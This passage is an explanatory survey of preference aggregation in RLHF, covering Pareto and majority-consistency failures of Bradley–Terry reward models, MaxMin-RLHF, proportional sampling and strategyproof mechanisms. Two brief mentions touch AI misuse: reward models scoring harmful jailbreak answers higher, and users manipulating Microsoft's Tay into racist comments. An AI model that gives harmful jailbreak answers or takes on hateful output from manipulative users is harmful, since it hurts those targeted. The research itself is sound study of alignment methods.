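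This division of labour is sensible, but it still requires aggregating preferences. People disagree about what counts as harm to others and which topics are value-laden, yet the boundary has to be the same for everyone. Gârbacea proposes settling it through open deliberation that people can contest, which is itself a way of combining preferences.

Some decisions can't vary between people. A kidney can go to only one patient, and a car can't swerve differently for each person in the road. In other cases, variation is possible but expensive. Kim and colleagues note that US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, which would be very burdensome if each user had a different control policy. A manufacturer might therefore offer three or five policies even if it had enough data to train one for each user.

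When everyone must share one model, Park and colleagues propose learning individual reward models first and combining them with an explicit rule, which can range from the minimum to the average to the maximum. But an explicit rule is also easier to exploit. In one of their examples, every annotator divides 100% between two answers. One annotator gives the first answer 60%, and all the others give it 20%. The rule takes the lowest figure each answer receives and rescales the two results to add up to 100%, so the first answer gets 33%. If the lone annotator exaggerates and reports 87%, the first answer gets 60%, which is the share that annotator wanted.

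Park and colleagues show that charging annotators for the loss their reports impose on others can make honest reporting the best strategy. They suggest that a government could collect these charges through taxes, or that AI companies could build them into annotators' pay, though most current RLHF systems have no such charges.

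## When the joint model contradicts a unanimous or majority preference

Some failures of a joint model can be recognised without a welfare measure. If every agent prefers a to b but the joint model scores b higher, its ranking of that pair serves none of them. Pareto optimality rules this out by requiring the joint model to rank a above b whenever every agent prefers a. Pairwise majority consistency goes further, requiring the joint model to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority votes on all pairs form a single consistent ranking. It imposes no requirement if the votes form a cycle.

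The agents can also be the written principles that some developers use to train chatbots, as in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). One principle favours the more helpful response, and another favours the less toxic one. A joint model that violates Pareto optimality could give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

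### Free scores respect unanimity

A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each option satisfies Pareto optimality if the data compare every pair equally often. In that case, the fit ranks options by Borda score, and if every agent prefers a to b, a has the higher Borda score. Every agent who prefers b to a third option c also prefers a to c, so a's win rate against c is at least as high as b's. Option a also wins all its comparisons with b, so its total is higher.

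The argument can fail when some comparisons are missing. Suppose three agents rank four options abdc, dcab and cabd. All three prefer a to b, but two of the three prefer b to d, two prefer d to c, and two prefer c to a. If the data contain only the last three pairs, the fitted model scores b above d, d above c and c above a, each by ln 2. It therefore predicts that b would beat a 89% of the time.

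Even with complete data, free scores don't guarantee pairwise majority consistency. In the earlier colour example, the majority votes rank blue first, then red, then green, but the fit puts red first. Training on majority labels instead of individual answers fixes this. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. This rule satisfies both conditions when the scores are free.

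### Linear scores can break it

Reward models have to score responses that weren't in their training data, so they compute scores from features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, which they call linear social choice, where the agents and the joint model all rank options by weighted sums of the same numerical features. They prove that fitting such a model with the logistic loss, or almost any other convex loss, can violate both conditions, even when every agent ranks every option.

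Their counterexample has six options, which are a, b, c and near-copies of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a numerical version in which 60% of agents have weights (1, 1) and 40% have weights (−1, 0). The table leaves out the near-copies of a and b, which are 0.01 to the left of the originals.

| Option | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Joint score |
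|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the joint model prefers c. The joint scores assume that agents choose without noise, which makes the best-fitting weights about (0.26, 0.02). The model also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 60% are a majority and rank c′ above c.

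The joint model respects unanimity on every possible pair only if its weights are a combination of the agents' weights with no negative coefficients. Here the only combination that gives (0.26, 0.02) multiplies the majority's weights by 0.02 and the minority's by about −0.24. The model rewards the first feature, which the minority dislikes, and gives almost no weight to the second, which the majority likes just as much as the first.

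More data makes this failure more certain. Rawat simulated noisy choices from these two groups, with between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair. As the number grew, the share of simulations in which the Bradley–Terry fit violated each condition rose to 100%. (The original proof contains an incorrect value for one agent's weights, but the theorem survives the correction.)

### A contradiction with a single agent

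Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure using a case with only one agent, and so no disagreement. The agent's weights are (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1, and the options are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), where δ is much smaller than ε. The joint model's weights must have length 1.

When ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the agent values a at 0.1, c at 0.009 and b at 0, and so ranks them a, c, b. If the model uses the agent's own weights, rescaled to length 1, it ranks them correctly, with a total loss of 1.98. If it uses (1, 0) instead, it puts b above c, but the loss falls to 1.32. Reversing c and b adds only 0.01 to the loss because their features barely differ. In the other two comparisons, the options differ much more in the first feature, so putting all the weight there makes the model much more confident about them. The best weights are almost exactly (1, 0), so the model ranks b above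 c even though its only agent prefers c.

This would not happen without the length limit, because weights of (100, 1000) point in the agent's direction and predict all three choices almost perfectly. Under the limit, the weights can't be large enough to predict every choice that well, so the fit prioritizes comparisons that are common or that involve large differences in features.

Disagreement limits the weights even when nobody imposes a budget, just as Carla's vote kept the pooled score gap finite. If 60% of agents choose a over b and 40% choose b, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.4, where it is 0.67. At a gap of 9 it is 3.6, because the model then gives almost no probability to the choice that 40% of agents made. When the disputed pairs together cover every direction in the feature space, the weights cannot grow large in any direction. Fitting a unanimous preference between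 two similar options then has to be traded off against fitting the other preferences, and the joint model can end up contradicting it.

### Polynomials and small neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models, with polynomial scores of any fixed degree, can still violate both conditions. Violations can occur with only two features and three agents, under any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below, and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, such as the logistic loss.

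In the construction, two agents care only about the first feature, x, and one cares only about the second, y. All three prefer higher values. The options lie on lines where y falls twice as fast as x rises, so the agents disagree about almost every pair. On these lines the score −x − y increases with x, as the majority prefers, and the options are placed so that this score fits the votes as well as scores chosen separately for each option could. There are also enough options that no other polynomial of the same degree fits equally well. If a near-copy of one option is added that is slightly better on both features, every agent prefers the copy, but the fitted score is close to −x − y and so ranks the copy lower.

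The violation requires a different set of options for each degree, with 8 options for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any one set, a polynomial of high enough degree could score every option independently, and the violation would disappear. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed degree avoids the violation on all datasets, but it doesn't show that flexibility never helps.

The result for neural networks is narrower, covering only those with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every fixed width of at least two, there is some finite bound on the parameters for which the fitted network can violate Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks on fixed features, and of transformers, the networks behind chatbots.

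*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that even features that distinguish every response cannot make a single score fit cyclic preferences. Features that merge all the responses in a cycle avoid the conflict only because the model can no longer tell those responses apart.

### Spreading the comparisons evenly

The other way to keep ordinary training is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear scores and assume that the comparisons cover all directions in feature space equally, that the two options in each comparison are always the same distance apart, and that at least two agents have different directions. The fitted model then satisfies Pareto optimality on every possible pair, including pairs not in the data.

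In this setting, an agent's loss depends only on the length of the joint weight vector and its angle to the agent's weight vector. If the model contradicted a unanimous preference, we could rotate the joint vector towards that preference without changing its length. This would bring it closer to every agent's vector and lower every agent's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit. For the Bradley–Terry loss, symmetry implies that the fitted vector points in the direction of the average of the agents' vectors, each rescaled to length 1.

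Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case in which the directions are evenly spread but the distances are unequal, and the model contradicts a preference shared by two nearly opposed agents. Developers can make the distances equal by rescaling each feature difference to length 1 before computing the loss, which leaves the preferences of linear agents unchanged. Spreading the directions evenly is harder, since it may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Response features often number in the hundreds, and nobody has yet worked out how many comparisons would be enough.

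Even ideal data do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. If two-thirds of agents have weights (1, 0) and one-third have (0, 1), the fitted weights are proportional to (2, 1). The majority favours a change of +1 in the first feature and −3 in the second, but the model gives that change a negative score. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a flaw. A model that always followed the majority would have to give the second group no weight at 49% of agents, and the first group no weight as soon as the second reached 51%.

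### A rule based on Copeland scores

Majority labels help less with linear scores than with unconstrained ones. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting to majority labels gives pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear model can represent the majority ranking. However, any rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can violate Pareto optimality.

The proof uses an option that beats eight others by majority vote but that no linear model can rank first, because its features are too close to the middle of theirs. The model therefore has to rank another option above it. Whichever option the rule picks, there is a set of five agents with exactly the same majority votes who all prefer the middle option to the one picked. The rule uses only the majority votes, so it produces the same ranking for each of these sets.

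Ge and colleagues therefore add unanimity as a separate constraint. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it places the option with the highest Copeland score among those a linear model could rank there without changing the positions already filled or contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality, and it satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear model can represent the majority ranking. If more than half the agents rank an option first, so does the rule, and the option in first place stays there if an agent moves it up. In Rawat's simulation, the rule never violated Pareto optimality, and from 100 comparisons per pair it always returned the majority ranking.

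These guarantees come with drawbacks. For m options, the rule may require solving about m²/2 linear programmes (problems of optimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints), or two million for 2,000 options. Applying it also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and a sample of annotators can easily miss the one person who disagrees. Two groups that separately produce the same ranking may produce a different one when combined. The rule chooses only a ranking, so it doesn't determine the size of the score gaps, which reinforcement learning uses.

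The rule also assumes that each agent's ranking is linear in the features. If it isn't, there may be no linear model that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing.

### Linear programmes with slack

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and add a separate correction, or slack, to each option's linear score. For example, if three options have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no linear score can rank the middle option first, but a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for the middle option rank it first.

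A single linear programme finds the weights and corrections that minimise total slack while making the winner of each unanimous or majority preference score higher by a fixed margin. If the majority votes form a cycle, the method first orders the options by how many majority votes they lose, then drops the votes that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because an option that everyone prefers to another always loses fewer majority votes. The programme has a solution for every dataset, and the corrected scores satisfy both conditions. They also rank first any option that beats all the others by majority vote.

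However, a new response has no correction, so only the linear part can score it, and the guarantees do not cover the linear part. A second version of the programme therefore adds a penalty for pairs that the linear part gets wrong or separates by too little, but it uses more slack.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on real rankings from an experiment in AI-assisted deliberation, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They used 500 questions and features from a text-embedding model that turns a text into 768 numbers, then repeated the test with compressed features. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each model reversed, and "majority" excludes unanimous preferences.

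| Number of features | Unanimous: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous: penalised programme | Majority: Bradley–Terry | Majority: penalised programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | **8.3** | 9.3 | 31.4 | **28.2** |
| 250 | **6.3** | 8.0 | 29.7 | **24.7** |
| 500 | **3.3** | 5.1 | 26.4 | **16.1** |
| 768 | 2.2 | **0.4** | 22.7 | **1.7** |

With all 768 features, the programme did far better than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting on both measures. With compressed features, the programme still followed majorities more often, but Bradley–Terry fitting contradicted fewer unanimous preferences. This makes sense because a five-to-nothing vote counts for more than a three-to-two vote in the Bradley–Terry loss, while the programme requires the same margin for both.

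The comparison at 768 features probably makes the programme look better than it is. Nasipuri and colleagues capped each Bradley–Terry weight at 1 in absolute value and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps. A cap on the weights produces the contradiction in the one-agent example. The programme had the same cap, but it needed a margin of only 0.00001, so the cap hardly constrained it. They also counted reversals on the rankings used for fitting, which is weak evidence of how either model would treat new statements.

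### Near-copies and real reward models

The counterexamples with near-copies matter, even though they look artificial, because a linear model repeats its mistake about the copies on a larger scale. In the example with six options, the joint model prefers c to c′ by a score gap of only 0.002, which would hardly affect a chatbot's behaviour. But it gives a new response with features (−1, 2), which is worth 1 to every agent, a score of about −0.2, well below c. This happens because the near-copies are the only unanimous evidence in that direction, and they are too close together to have much influence.

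Something similar could happen with real text. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often generate many near-duplicate answers. Two medical answers might differ only in one digit of a dose. Their features would be almost the same, even though everyone prefers the correct answer. If pairs with larger feature differences dominate training, the model may learn little from this pair.

There are also reasons to expect fewer violations in practice. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear model can produce any ranking when the number of options is at most one more than the number of features and the features are not specially arranged. It then behaves like a model that can score each option freely, which respects unanimity if the comparisons are complete. But reward models use the same weights for all prompts, so the options include every response in the dataset, and these usually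 far outnumber the features. Real reward models can also adjust their features during training, while the theorems and the deliberation test keep them fixed. The 2.2% of unanimous preferences reversed at 768 features is therefore a rough indication that such errors occur in simple models, and the rate for a full reward model could be higher or lower.

Unanimity is also rare among large groups of annotators, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, so Pareto optimality is a weak test of a model trained on thousands of people's choices. It matters more when the agents are a handful of principles. Developers can then look for violations directly, because a language model can easily judge the same pair of responses on each principle. If the judgments are right, any pair in which one response wins on every principle but gets the lower reward is a violation.

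## Whose preferences count, and by how much

A pooled fit gives every comparison the same weight, so agents who supply more comparisons have more influence. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose response a over response b twice, while Carla chooses b over a ten times. Response a wins four of the 14 comparisons, and the best-fitting score difference, a minus b, is ln(4/10) ≈ −0.92. The fitted model ranks b first, although two of the three agents prefer a.

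An analyst who knows who made each comparison can divide each agent's loss by nᵢ, the number of comparisons that agent made:

L(r) = Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ log(1 + e^(−(r(winnerᵢⱼ) − r(loserᵢⱼ))))

Ann, Bob and Carla then each have a total weight of 1, and the score difference returns to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The estimate becomes noisier, because Ann's two answers now count as much as Carla's ten. If all answers are equally noisy, the 14 weighted comparisons are about as informative as eight unweighted ones.

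Even when agents are weighted equally, those who answer more consistently have more influence. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measures this consistency by β, the multiplier on an agent's utilities. Suppose one agent with a β of 3 prefers response a by 1 unit, and another with a β of 0.5 prefers response b by 1 unit. The first chooses a 95% of the time, but the second chooses b only 62% of the time. Response a therefore wins 66.5% of the pooled comparisons, about the same as if two out of three agents had voted for it.

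### Over-represented groups

The same arithmetic applies to groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled win rate as

P(a ≻ b) = Σ η(u) P_u(a ≻ b), summed over all groups u

where P_u is the win rate within group u and η(u) is the group's share of the comparisons. They used GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups with different tastes and varied the ratio between the groups. With equal numbers, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. At two to one, its accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, no better than a coin toss, and at ten to one it fell to 42%. Accuracy for the larger group stayed at 72–73%.

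Developers can correct an unbalanced sample with survey weights. If a group makes up half the users but only 10% of the annotators, each of its comparisons gets a weight of 5, and comparisons from everyone else get a weight of 0.56. This requires knowing who the users are and which groups matter.

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a college-admissions chatbot, the sample is unrepresentative and the stakes are unequal. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants by 1 unit of utility. The remaining 20% prefer the grant information by 10 units, because it affects whether they can afford college. If nobody makes mistakes, customers choose the grant information in 20% of comparisons, so it gets a low score. Yet its average utility is higher than that of the other content by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units.

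Giving each customer equal weight doesn't change the result, because most customers prefer other content. Survey weights help if the company wants to serve students in general. If half of those students come from low-income families, weighting raises the win rate to 50%. Raising it further would require giving low-income students extra weight because they have more at stake, but the comparisons don't include information about how much each student has at stake.

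### Averaging over agents

Instead of reweighting votes, developers can estimate each agent's reward function and train the model to maximise the average,

(1/k) Σ Jᵢ(π)

where k is the number of agents and Jᵢ(π) is agent i's expected reward under policy π. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this objective. It takes stakes into account if the reward functions share a common scale. The main objection is that a large group can still outweigh a small one whenever the small group's losses are not much larger per person. A utilitarian would reply that this is correct, because each person's gains and losses should count equally.

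Chakraborty and colleagues came closest to testing equal weighting when they compared balanced and unbalanced data. They fitted a single reward model to preferences from two groups, mixed at different ratios, and used it to train Tulu2-7B, an open-weight language model. GPT-4 then judged the trained model's answers against the original model's from each group's point of view. The table gives the win rates for three pairs of groups, with the larger group first. The last column is for their own method, described below.

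| Pair of groups | One reward model, 10:1 | One reward model, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
| P2 | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
| P3 | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

Balancing the data raised the smaller group's win rate by 7 to 8 percentage points and hardly affected the larger group's. The test used only 50 prompts, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern was the same for all three pairs.

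### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF uses the egalitarian minimum, applied to groups. It looks for the policy π that maximises

min over u of E[r_u(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_u is group u's reward function, y is a response from π, and the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. If the groups are unknown, the method first clusters the annotators and fits a reward model to each cluster. At every training step it then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. As *MPO* (2025) points out, the minimum is what remains of a weighted sum of rewards after choosing the weights that make the sum as low as possible. The method is therefore a weighted average in which all the weight follows whichever group is currently worst off.

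MaxMin-RLHF did better than a single reward model for the smaller group in all three pairs. But its reward models were trained on data from evenly divided users, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 column. In P2 and P3, balancing the data accounts for most of the improvement over the 10:1 model, and MaxMin-RLHF adds only 2 to 3 points.

Maximising the minimum utility can greatly reduce utility for everyone outside the worst-off group. Suppose one policy gives nine groups a utility of 10 and a tenth group 1, and another gives the nine groups 2 and the tenth 1.1. Under this rule the second policy is chosen, however few people the tenth group contains, although each of the nine groups loses 8 units and the tenth gains only 0.1. There was little sign of such a loss in the experiments. Across the three pairs, the larger group's win rate under MaxMin-RLHF was at most 1.1 points below its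 best result with any single reward model, but 50 prompts are too few to detect a loss of a few points. In a smaller test with film reviews, one group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short positive review could please both. Developers who worry about the loss can use a power mean between the average and the minimum.

If a badly off group is also small, the method has little data from which to learn the group's preferences. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the two groups close to parity. Their alternative keeps the max-min objective but uses features shared across groups, with separate weights for each.

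They compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief answers and the minority preferred detailed step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave about 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
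|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | – | – | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, probably because they then had enough data to learn preferences that the shared features missed. MaxMin's mathematics score fell when the minority grew from 1% to 5%, which suggests that chance in training affected the results substantially.

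For every group, Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This looks too optimistic for tiny groups, because the lower bound of Park and colleagues implies that a group's own weights can be learned only from its own comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues also show that the max-min aim requires extra data to identify which group is worst off. The amount their proof requires grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next, measured by the entropy of each group's ideal policy. Halving the gap therefore requires about 16 times as much data.

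### Keeping a set of reward functions

Developers can also postpone the choice of weights by learning several reward functions. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treat every comparison in the data as a separate objective, which a reward function r passes if it scores the winner above the loser. They look for functions that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that there is no other function r′ with

passₖ(r′) ≥ passₖ(r) for every comparison k, and passₖ(r′) > passₖ(r) for at least one

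where passₖ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If every group judges every pair without mistakes, each group's own reward function meets this condition. Any function that passes all of the group's comparisons ranks every pair the same way, so it can't pass any additional ones.

Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL) starts with many random candidates. It shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order. At each comparison, it discards the candidates that fail, unless all of them fail. The survivor enters the next generation, and the process repeats with new shuffles and small random changes to the candidates. Because a different comparison comes first each time, a minority's comparisons sometimes take priority.

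On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data used earlier to detect hidden disagreement, POPL's average score was higher for the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt 17.6% of the time. Using the 10th percentile of its scores instead lowered this to 15.0%. The rate was 25% for the standard reward model and 13% for the best distributional one. POPL's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.1% with the average and 65.7% with the 10th percentile, slightly below the standard model's.

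A set of reward functions doesn't by itself determine how a chatbot should respond. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say that a few comparisons from a user can select the most suitable function, and that a developer who needs one policy can use the whole set to avoid responses that some group would strongly dislike. Mistakes are harder to deal with, because a careless answer can keep a candidate in the set just as a real minority preference can. The guarantee also weakens when groups judge different pairs. If one group's only comparison is a over b and another's is d over c, a function that agrees with both comparisons may still be wrong about each group's view of the pair it didn't judge.

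### Influence in proportion to numbers

A pooled fit followed by unrestricted training gives a 51% majority everything. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each group's favourite response to appear roughly as often as the group's share of the population. If w(y) is the share of agents who rank y first, their condition is

π(y) / w(y) ≥ α for every response y

and α = 1 means exact proportionality. Picking an agent at random and using that agent's favourite would achieve this, but pairwise win rates don't reveal how many agents rank each response first. They do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks y first chooses it over every alternative, so w(y) can't exceed y's lowest win rate, u(y). The method makes each response's probability proportional to this limit:

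π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z), summed over all responses z

In the earlier example with five voters and three colours, the lowest win rates are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0% for green. The method therefore picks blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which matches the voters' first choices. The match is worse if half the agents rank three options abc and half rank them cba. Every win rate is then 50%, so the method picks each option a third of the time, although nobody ranks b first, and α is 2/3. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise win rates can guarantee an α above 2/M for M options.

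In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, reward-based training and Nash learning won 78% and 77% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, but both had an α of 0. The proportional rule had an α of 0.49 but won only 60%. Another test used a language model trained on general instructions, with simulated groups that preferred different styles of answer. The proportional rule raised α from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50, while the win rate fell from 84.8% to 84.0%. GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the answers in that test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

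The main objection to proportionality is that it sometimes gives people a response most of them dislike, as the drop from 78% to 60% suggests. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing an option that beats every other by majority vote, since the minority's favourite would then never be chosen. Kim and colleagues respond with an adjustable version that multiplies each u(y) by e^(βu(y)). A β of 0 gives the proportional rule, and a large β puts most of the probability on the response with the highest u(y). The proportional rule also counts only first choices, so a compromise that is everyone's second choice gets no credit.

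### Choosing whom to ask next

The aims so far take the data as given, but developers can also decide whose answers to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who uses a language model to predict most people's choices and can afford real answers for only some comparisons. The predictions are worse for some people than for others. Let Uᵢ be 1 minus the average squared error of the labels for person i, where a real answer has no error. The developer chooses which comparisons to ask about so as to maximise

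Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

with a small constant ε, and with a logarithm in place of the power when ρ is 0. The weights wᵢ can favour a target group, and a lower ρ gives more priority to people whose choices the model predicts badly. The method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), repeatedly asks the question with the largest expected gain, which is approximately

expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1)

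The paper estimates the reduction in error by comparing the first model's predictions with those of three other language models. With its settings of ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, an improvement for someone at U = 0.77 counts about 58% more than the same improvement for someone at U = 0.87.

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on simulated people from four regions, with real answers for 20% of comparisons. Policies trained on the resulting data recovered 75–86% of the improvement in average prediction that a full set of real answers would bring. The best alternative recovered 50–59%.

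With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a target group containing 10% of the people gave that group over a third of the questions during data collection. Its label quality rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but label quality fell on average and for the worst-off tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced these losses but also the target group's gain. After training, the choice of whom to favour had little effect and mattered less than finding informative questions. In the two regions where the researchers compared four settings, each measure of the policy's accuracy varied by at most 0.13 points, whereas using WAPA instead of random questions gained at least 0.37. The "real" answers in these tests were synthetic, and utility here means the accuracy of the data, not the benefit people get from the chatbot.

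### Exaggerating to move the joint model

All these methods assume people answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain by lying, because a pooled fit follows the Borda count. In the colour example, red wins with seven victories to blue's six, although three of the five voters like blue best. If two of those three pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to five victories and blue comes first.

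People can exaggerate through their behaviour too. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, study a robot that learns one reward function from several people's demonstrations. The reward function is fitted so that the robot's expected behaviour matches the average demonstration. Suppose nine people drive the robot at a speed of 5 and a tenth wants 8. If the tenth person honestly demonstrates 8, the average is 5.3. To bring the average to 8, they would have to demonstrate 10 × 8 − 45 = 35. If the top speed is 10, their best lie is to demonstrate 10, which gives an average of 5.5. A computer can find the best exaggeration quickly even in more complicated cases, so the method can't rely on exaggeration being too hard to calculate.

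Fickinger and colleagues point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. Giving each user equal weight would have limited the effect of sending so many messages, but not the effect of their being so extreme.

A method is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises estimated average utility is strategyproof. For the second method, they construct a case in which a single dishonest agent reduces average utility almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

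Requiring a rule to be strategyproof, meaning that honesty is every agent's best strategy, can also lower average utility. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a rule must either follow one fixed agent or choose between two fixed options. That agent may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be nearly worthless to all. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with k agents, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average utility in the worst case.

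This result allows for every possible set of preferences and policies. If a policy can adjust each feature independently, the developer can estimate every agent's weight on each feature and use the median. If three agents have weights of 1, 2 and 9, the third gains nothing by reporting 90, because the median is still 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a cautious version of this rule is approximately strategyproof, and that the incentive to lie shrinks as agents supply more comparisons. Under their assumptions, the rule also approaches the best average utility as the number of agents and the number of comparisons both grow. But the median resists exaggeration by ignoring how strong the extreme preferences are. If Ann, Bob and Carla have utility differences of +1, +1 and −10, the median is +1, so the option Ann and Bob slightly prefer beats the one Carla strongly prefers.

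### Payments and shared control

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile while still taking into account how strongly each agent prefers an option. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that without payments, groups can usually gain by misreporting to a training process that maximises total welfare. Under the kind of scheme that Park and colleagues propose, agents pay for the loss that their reports impose on others. Carla's report of −10 changes the choice from a to b, which leaves Ann and Bob worse off by 2 units in total, so she pays 2 and is still 8 better off. If her true difference were −1.5, the total of honest reports would favour a. She could get b by lying, but she would pay 2 for a gain of 1.5.

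This works only if everyone's utility can be measured in money and a unit of money is worth the same to each person. The second condition fails in the Pell Grant example, because the low-income students have the most at stake and the least ability to pay.

Shared control relies on the consequences of people's own actions instead. In an earlier paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) proposed letting people operate a robot before it acts for the group. Each person receives the reward from their own turn, so a misleading demonstration costs them something. The later paper gives person i's objective as

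β Rᵢ(own demonstration) + E[Rᵢ(robot's later behaviour)]

where β is the importance of the demonstration itself. Suppose each person and the robot take one action each, with rewards that are whole numbers from 0 to M. A lie that gives up the best action costs at least β and can gain at most M, so honesty is the best strategy if β exceeds M. Smaller values also help. With three voters, three options and a simple vote for the favourite, the share of possible preferences that make lying worthwhile falls from one-third to one-ninth when people's own actions matter as much as the robot's.

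Paid annotators usually have no such reason to be honest, since they don't have to use the response they pick. A chatbot user choosing between two answers to their own question does have that reason, at least if they need the answer.
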